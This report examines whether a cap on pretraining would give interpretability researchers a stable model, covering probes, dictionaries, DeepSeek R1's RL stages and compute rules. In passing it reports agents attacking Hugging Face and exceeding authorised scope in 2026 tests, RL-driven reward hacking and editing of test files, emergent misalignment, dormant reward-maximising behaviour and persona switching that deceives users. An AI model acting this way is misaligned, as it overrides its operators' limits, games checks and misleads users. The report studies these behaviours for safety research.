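# Interpreting AI models whose pretraining is capped while post-training continues

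## What a cap on pretraining fixes and what it leaves free

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models work internally. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and try to work out what they represent. This work is slow, and developers replace their models quickly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. One way to slow the growth of model intelligence is to cap pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers could use only an agreed amount of computing power for that stage, but they could go on training the models they already have. Would such a cap give interpretability researchers a fixed object to study?

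A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file, so in one sense researchers always have a fixed model to study. But the checkpoint that matters for safety is the one people are using, and a developer can replace it without any more pretraining. Researchers therefore need to know whether what they learn about one checkpoint still holds for the next, which depends on what happens to the weights in between.

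### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss at a position is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, an essay on AI law, writes that leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens and that the loss falls predictably as data and compute grow.

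Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. This keeps the same loss but trains the model to predict a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes one large case, in which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen base models on 800,000 samples that it had curated with its reasoning model, R1.

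Preference training starts with people, or another model, comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. In the classic version, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the main model to maximise the average of r − β·KL. Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the main model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how strongly the training penalises that movement.

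Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards replaces the rater with a test that a computer can run. For example, if two of a model's eight attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, the update makes the tokens in those two attempts more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer, so any route that reaches it gets the same reward.

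Agentic fine-tuning applies these methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps: it searches, runs code, reads the error and tries again. Some of it is supervised fine-tuning on recordings of successful runs. Much of it is RL, and there a single score at the end may have to reward or punish hundreds of separate actions. (The order here is a simplification, since developers repeat and mix the stages.)

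Outsiders can forecast pretraining better than RL. Pretraining has scaling laws, but Patel said to Amodei in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that no one has published an equivalent for RL. A cap on pretraining therefore fixes the better understood input and leaves RL free to grow.

### What stays put under a cap

A cap on pretraining fixes an amount of computation, and existing rules suggest what form it could take. Caputo explains that the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds trigger duties and do not forbid anything, and Caputo doubts that the Act's wording covers the compute behind reasoning models unless it is stretched. According to the newsletter writer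 thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time and suggested that the industry use this figure to measure its pace. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so this figure also measures pretraining.

A cap on the pretraining budget would often fix the base weights too, and with them the architecture. A new pretraining run at the old size costs about as much as the last one and may gain little, so a developer has reason to keep building on the base weights it already has. In each of the four model families Tsatsos studied, the base model and its two successors share an architecture and a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), so a prompt produces the same number of activations, each of the same length, in all three.

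But a cap doesn't guarantee this. A developer could use the same budget to train a new base model on better data and stay within the rules. That would be the worst case for interpretability, because a network trained from new random weights need not store anything where the old one did.

Developers also keep control of everything after pretraining. They can change the weights, and therefore the behaviour, through post-training. They can also add tools, memory and new instructions, or let the model think for longer before it answers. These additions leave the weights unchanged but can still cause trouble for researchers, because a model forty steps into a web-browsing task is computing activations on text quite unlike the short prompts on which most people fit their interpretability tools. In this report, "capped-scale model" means only that the model's pretraining compute may not grow, whatever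 its developer does to it afterwards.

### How a probe and a dictionary read a model

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, but three are enough to show how the tools work.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some property from activations. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. The probe predicts that the property is present when the score is above zero. For example, a probe for harmful requests might have w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −1. If a harmful prompt gives x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.9), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.3. If a harmless one gives x = (0.7, 0.4, 0.1), the score is −0.3. The researcher needs labelled examples to find w and b. Tsatsos used 450 prompts in which harmless questions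 share alarming words with harmful ones, such as "killing" a Python process and "killing" a person. The fitting is ordinary logistic regression and takes very little computing.

A probe can only find the property someone trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is an attempt to list the contents of an activation without saying in advance what to look for. It has to deal with what Amodei's essay calls superposition: models pack far more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the method as two steps:

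f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The first step turns the activation x into a long list f, and the function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from the few entries that are left, each multiplied by its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the error of the rebuilt vector plus a charge λ for every non-zero entry. Those directions are the features. (Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latents" for them, and keep "features" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to use.)

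Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with no offsets and a threshold of 1.8. The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) has dot products of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 with the three directions. Only the third passes the threshold, and 2.0 × d3 rebuilds x exactly. Directions d1 and d2 together could also rebuild x exactly, but using two features instead of one would double the sparsity penalty. Someone then reads the texts that activate each feature and labels it. Suppose they label d3 "flattery" and d1 "cooking".

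### Why each tool belongs to one checkpoint

w and W_dec describe the representations of one particular checkpoint. Frozen transfer applies them unchanged to another checkpoint. This requires the successor to preserve the old representation closely enough for the old classifier to still separate the classes, a condition Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption.

The probe above shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether that condition holds. If post-training adds (1, 2, 0) to the activation of the harmful prompt, the change is larger than the activation itself, but the score stays at 1.3 because the change is perpendicular to w. If post-training instead subtracts only 0.7 from the third number, the score falls to −0.1 and the probe classifies the harmful prompt as safe. If the same subtraction also applies to the harmless prompt, its score falls to −1.7, so the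 harmful prompt still scores higher and a new cutoff repairs the probe. This is drift, a change in where or how strongly the model represents a property. Loss is worse, because no cutoff or refitted probe would separate the two prompts.

A dictionary can also fail less visibly, by reconstructing an activation well but giving it the wrong label. If post-training turns the model's flattery direction by 16 degrees, a flattering text gives (1.6, 1.2). The old dictionary still labels this as flattery, at 1.92, and misses about 8% of the vector's squared length. If the direction turns by 53 degrees instead, the same text gives (2, 0), which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly but labels as cooking. Such an exact match is unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but a good reconstruction score on a new checkpoint doesn't establish that the old labels still hold.

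The alternative to frozen transfer is to refit the tool, which takes far more work for a dictionary than for a probe. Refitting a probe means running a few hundred labelled prompts through the new model. Each dictionary covers only one model, layer and site within the layer, so Gemma Scope contains more than 400 of them. Training them took over 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, which a new checkpoint makes out of date. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of the two smaller base models, but only three of the 42 layers in the instruction-tuned 9B model, which is closer to what people talk to.

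### Behaviour, representation and motivation

"How much does post-training change a model?" runs together at least three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

Post-training can change a model's behaviour, which anyone can test from the outside. It can also change the internal representations, so that the same input produces different activations or the same direction in activation space comes to mean something else. Either can change without the other. If training rotates the activations at one layer and adjusts the next layer to match, the model's answers stay identical, but every interpretability tool fitted to that layer beforehand and kept fixed may break. Training could instead weaken only the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The model would then comply with requests it used to refuse, while a probe for harmful requests would work as well as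 before.

The remaining question is whether motivations become harder to read. A motivation here is a disposition towards some outcome that explains a model's behaviour across situations, and the term implies nothing about experience. Anyone can label a prompt as harmful by reading it, but no one can label an ordinary model's motive by looking at the model, because a model disposed to do the task and one disposed to get a high score act alike wherever the scoring is accurate. Asking the model doesn't settle it either, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. So every existing probe could still work after a round of RL while a new motive goes undetected because nobody had a probe for it. A dictionary from before that round might have no direction for the new motive, and would describe it using nearby old features.

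### The case for a target that holds still

Interpretability studies often take months. In Tsatsos's four model families, each base model had at least two successors within months. A result on a checkpoint that no one uses any more is useful only if it also holds for its successors, and a fixed base model would remove that worry.

A cap on pretraining would save less repeated work on probes than on dictionaries and circuits (chains of features that carry out a computation). Methods carry over to a new model even when the fitted numbers don't, and a probe is easy to refit. With dictionaries and circuits, much of the labour goes into checking what the parts mean. Even for these, keeping the model fixed doesn't guarantee consistent results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that in 2024 and 2025 different teams mapped the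 same model and got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

Amodei's April 2025 essay is the best-known argument for giving this work more time. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and feared that very powerful systems would arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. His remedy was to use export controls on chips to secure a lead of a year or two over China, and then to "spend" part of it on interpretability. The two numbers don't meet. A year or two is a small part of 5 to 10, so on his own estimate most of the work would still have to happen while models were changing, and what researchers learned from one model would have to help them with the next. (Anthropic's nearer goal, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, asks for less time but is also less than the full scan.)

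Amodei has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he says developers must slow the improvement of capabilities. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the risks from the weak models of that time. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants the time for. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wrote that people so far understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models.

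Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", even though it lists the ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of the model. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. This would restrict how a developer uses the model but leave the developer free to keep training it.

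Rodriguez (2026), in the popular explainer *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and researchers could keep studying today's models. That is true if companies also stop post-training, so that the models stay fixed. A limit on pretraining alone is much weaker, by the one estimate available. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research and development continued. The delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

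## How much models have changed without larger pretraining

Since late 2024, several developers have improved their models a great deal while keeping pretraining the same size or shrinking it. A developer under a pretraining cap would do much the same, so these models show roughly how much models could still change under a cap.

### DeepSeek's models on one known base

DeepSeek provides the clearest example, because it released the model openly and described the training. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters (37 billion of them active for any one token) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes training this base with RL alone, without the usual supervised fine-tuning, to produce R1-Zero.

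Each training step used 32 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The update then weighted each attempt by its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the 16 attempts at that question. If four attempts are right, twelve are wrong and all use the correct format, each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

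The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, was weak here. Its coefficient β was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to the base model.

After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised it to 86.7%. The model also changed in ways the reward didn't specify. It wrote much longer reasoning, rechecked its own steps, began at one point to use the word "wait" far more often, and mixed English with Chinese.

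DeepSeek then built R1, the model it meant people to use, in four more stages.

| Checkpoint | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IFEval) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
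| R1 | RL with answer checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero and R1 are almost equal at mathematics but very different in conversation, so someone who tracked only the mathematics score would conclude that little had changed. The five checkpoints are also not successive stages of one training run, because Guo and colleagues made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base again instead of continuing from Dev2. An interpretability tool fitted to Dev2 would therefore have to work on a model trained separately from the same base, which seems a harder test than working on Dev2 after a little more training.

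Even in this case, some of the gain may depend on the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. A later section discusses how far RL creates abilities or only draws out what the base model already has. Either way, the gain counts as progress that a cap would allow, because the pretraining stayed the same.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI's models

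The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. OpenAI's charts show scores on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 while RL compute grew 10,000-fold. According to an earlier SemiAnalysis piece, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, o3 also learned to use tools, so it can zoom in on a picture, run a calculation and then continue reasoning.

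GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had probably used more than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. OpenAI's reasons seem to have been practical. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, keeping to the old trend would have meant a pretraining run of 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), which would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Post-training offered similar gains with much less compute. Under commercial pressure, OpenAI chose for a while to do roughly what a cap would have forced it to do, and still released a better model.

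But OpenAI doesn't publish the compute behind these models, which is why Epoch AI writes "likely". Outsiders also can't check that the base stayed the same. A developer could continue pretraining on new data between two releases and keep the old name. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model would then get some of the benefit of the larger model's pretraining, but its own compute figure wouldn't include that pretraining. From the outside, both would look like gains from RL. The SemiAnalysis claim is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's published checkpoints.

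### RL's share of training compute

DeepSeek's RL used little compute compared with pretraining. R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Epoch AI takes the chip's peak as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of it, against 15–35% for pretraining. RL runs use chips less efficiently because they spend much of their time generating attempts. On those assumptions, R1-Zero used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so the RL that raised the AIME score by 62 points used between 0.6% and 2.4% as much compute as the pretraining.

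Post-training's share of compute has since grown, although the figures are poor. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still called spending on RL generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure, from 2026, is for Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor disclosed that it had scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained base and had spent more compute on post-training than on pretraining. The post also claims that frontier laboratories in general now do the same, but one coding model isn't enough evidence for that.

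Comparisons of RL with pretraining depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining. A company that splits its chip time equally between the two would then use half as many FLOP on RL as on pretraining.

### Is RL running out of cheap gains?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, makes the best-known argument that RL is an inefficient use of compute. If he is right, a cap on pretraining might slow change more than the DeepSeek case suggests.

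Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the AIME score rising as the model thinks for longer, and the other shows it rising with more RL. Ord points out that both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, but the RL line is about half as steep. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the RL compute. As a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by some factor raises the score about as much as multiplying thinking time by the square root of that factor.

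Ord also argues that much of the improvement people credit to RL comes from longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that he takes to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added about 6 percentage points when the two models' reasoning was the same length. RL also taught the model to make good use of reasoning roughly 30 times as long, which added another 28 percentage points.

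Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is inefficient because it gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 later on. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it provides at most 0.47 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agentic task of a million tokens provides at most a hundredth of that. Ord suspects that this makes RL good at deepening narrow skills and bad at producing general ones.

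Ord argues that RL has still been worthwhile because it started with very little compute. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9% to total compute. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability, and then an end to gains from small increases in total compute.

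Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. The information argument also doesn't explain the slope. If RL were less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, its line would be further to the right but just as steep. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training continued. Longer attempts would make it less efficient, and DeepSeek's attempts did get longer during training, but this probably explains only part of what Ord found.

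Released models are also hard to compare because they can differ in their base, post-training and test settings. Sonnet 3.7, for example, may not have started from the model Ord assumed. To separate these effects, a developer would have to publish results for several rounds of RL on one base at a fixed thinking budget. Without such results, the continued improvement of frontier models in 2026 doesn't settle the argument. The benefit of long thinking also doesn't have to depend on thinking for long at the time of use. A developer can keep the long solutions that are correct and train the next model on them, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned small models on R1's output.

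Ord's argument seems strong on cost but seems to offer interpretability researchers little reassurance. Receiving only a bit per attempt limits how much the model can learn about the task from the reward, but it doesn't limit how far the weights move. R1-Zero's behavior changed a lot when it was trained on rewards of this kind.

### How rules count post-training

How a law counts training compute determines how much of this change a cap would restrain. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both count training compute, though neither forbids training. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Caputo has doubts about that wording, but one of the Act's recitals lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside pretraining. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough test under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's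 duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. SB 53, also from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds the compute from later fine-tuning and RL to that of the original run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The paper justifies the second limit by pointing out that 50 to 100 models were already above the first by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop people from changing them much.

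The draft also counts all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a developer couldn't get around a cap on pretraining by continuing to pretrain an old base under another name. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need inspectors' approval and could use only approved techniques, and the treaty's technical body could ask for checkpoints. Those checkpoints would be useful to interpretability researchers, who seldom see the stages between a base and a released model.

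Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute, but no one can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that post-training makes such predictions harder. It describes the link between compute and capability as fairly well studied for pretraining but very uncertain for post-training.

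We can see how the rules differ with an existing base that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, like V3, if we assume that R1-Zero's RL used 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the middle of the range above.

| Rule | RL allowed on the existing base | Compared with R1-Zero's RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining capped at 3 × 10^24 | No limit | No limit |
| All training together capped at 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | About 22 times as much |
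| MIRI's limit on each post-training run | 10^23 | About twice as much |

Under the first rule, the developer could use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as xAI apparently did. That would be 67 times the RL compute used for R1-Zero, and by Ord's rule of thumb it would help about as much as letting the model think eight times as long. The combined cap allows less RL, but the extra would still help as much as letting the model think nearly five times as long. Neither rule would keep the model fixed for researchers.

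Even MIRI's limit is loose by this measure. The whole R1-Zero run would fit under it unless DeepSeek's chips averaged more than 28% of their peak, which is well above the range Epoch AI assumes for RL. Inspectors could still refuse the run because it is above 10^22 FLOP, but the compute limit alone would have allowed the jump from 15.6% to 77.9%. The limit applies to each run separately, so a second run of the same size would also be within it.

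### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halted deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further RL.

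A cap on pretraining alone would not have required either of the two training halts. Both companies acted as if the immediate danger came from RL, and OpenAI kept Astra's base model, which suggests it expected different post-training to produce a better-behaved model.

But the halts could have more ordinary explanations. The base model is the most expensive part to replace, so a company would want to keep it even if it were at fault. RL is also the stage at which a model acts with real tools, so a company might stop it because agents can break out of a badly secured test environment, regardless of how training affects their motives. The halts therefore don't establish that RL produced the bad behaviour or that the base models are safe. They were also short. Two weeks is enough to repair a test environment, but many interpretability studies take months.

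## Arguments about what reinforcement learning does to a model's motives

After the training halts of 2026, it was still an open question whether RL gives models new motives or only brings out tendencies from pretraining. If it only brings out old tendencies, researchers working under a cap could study the base model once and expect much of what they learn to remain true. Nobody has settled this by theory alone, but the theories make different predictions, some of which can be checked in later sections.

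### Reweighting what the base model already does

The formal case for continuity comes from the objective used in preference training, r − β·KL, which rewards good outputs and charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out which model would score best on it. Let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability after training. The objective is then

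J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y))]

and the best possible model is

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). Training can't change the first term. The KL in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior.

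Suppose a base model, asked to fix some code, instead edits the test file in one attempt out of 1,000. Editing the tests earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of editing the tests by exp(10), or about 22,026, which gives 22.0. Everything else keeps its weight of 0.999. After rescaling, the model edits the tests with probability 22.0/23.0, or about 0.96. The divergence from the base model is about 6.4 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Editing the tests every time would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

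In one sense, RL has only reweighted what the base model already did. If the base model had zero probability of editing test files, RL would have left it at zero. But the two models are very different to use, because editing test files was a rare accident in the base model and is now the normal way to do the job.

Even the guarantee about zeros is weak, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a behaviour that earns one extra point by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. In practice, though, RL can reward a behaviour only after the model has tried it. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per training step, so a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear about every second step. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear about five times in the whole run, and one with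 a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear.

The formula also describes only outputs, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that a probe or dictionary will keep working.

### Where long RL runs depart from the formula

The formula assumes that the penalty always uses the same starting model as its reference. Developers often replace the reference model during long runs, as DeepSeek repeatedly did with R1-Zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that without such replacements the penalty can come to dominate and slow learning. Each replacement turns the last posterior into the new prior. If every round reached its optimum, n rounds at one β would have the same result as a single round at β/n. Ten rounds at a β of 1 would therefore take the test-editing model to the same 96% as one round at 0.1.

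Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale RL, leaves it out on the grounds that models move far from their starting point anyway when they learn to reason at length. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, however unlikely they were under the base model.

The formula also describes an end point of training that real runs stop short of. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, treats the result as only suggestive of what trained models do. The penalty may also do little to prevent bad behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it had about the same effect as stopping the training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes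 training Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a weaker judge, with β set at zero and at four values up to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking (high scores for work that didn't deserve them) at every setting.

A deeper problem is that the penalty keeps a model close to a base that only imitates people, and may imitate them badly in situations its data doesn't cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Every hypothesis H has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever maximises reward. Past data can't separate H from its twin, so the predictor must keep both and can only give the twin less weight for being more complicated.

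If it takes Δ extra bits to describe the twin, the twins keep at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's probability weight. RL can then produce a model that behaves normally until the event and maximises reward afterwards, with a total divergence of no more than Δ bits. For example, if Δ is 20, the divergence is at most 14 nats, about twice that in the test-editing example, however long the model runs after the event. More training data barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Nobody knows Δ for a real model, and real models aren't ideal predictors. Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, an open model, in this way and got behaviour that they call bad but not catastrophic.

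### New skills from old parts

In experiments on reasoning, a short run of RL often doesn't seem to take a model far beyond what its base could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that RL raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. The base model could already solve 94.5% of the same problems when given 256 tries.

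In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that longer training can do more. They used an artificial setting where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, then used RL to reward it for reducing a string to the right letter by any route. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

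It did so by inventing shortcuts that combined steps. For example, when one rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on problems about simplifying logic circuits.

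These results are compatible. RL can only reward what the model tries, but each round changes what the model is likely to try next, so a long run can reach procedures the model would almost never have tried at the start. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) is consistent with this. It describes RL as mostly keeping the model close to its starting point, while prolonged training on hard problems moves it far enough to make it forget easier ones. A cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to choose these long runs.

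All of these experiments measured skills. RL might build a motive in the same way, for example by combining a habit of working out what the grader rewards with a habit of hiding failed attempts, but nobody has observed this in these studies.

### Choosing a character

The best-developed argument for continuity in motives is the persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from an Anthropic essay of the same name. Pretraining text is full of people and fictional characters, and to predict what one of them will say next, a model needs some representation of what that character believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas. In their view, post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who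 would give it.

In a result called emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who quietly puts security holes in other people's software is probably malicious in other ways too, and that the model generalised accordingly. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts were explicit requests for insecure code, since a helpful character would also comply.

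Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and others found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Turning the feature up increased the bad behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have used a character the model had learned in pretraining. In an independent check, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion worked as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones, although the tuning had rearranged the representations.

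If the persona selection model is right, dangerous motives should be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and pretraining text would contain thousands of examples of each.

However, most of the experiments above used supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They note that RL has taught networks to play Go and chess from random weights, with no human characters to draw on, so it can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They expect that massively scaled-up post-training would give RL more opportunities to do this in language models. Their theory didn't seem to them to predict behaviour any worse in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression.

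They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which every persona is familiar but RL trains a new mechanism for switching between them. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know the answer, so no character is lying and a probe for lying might find nothing, but the user is still deceived.

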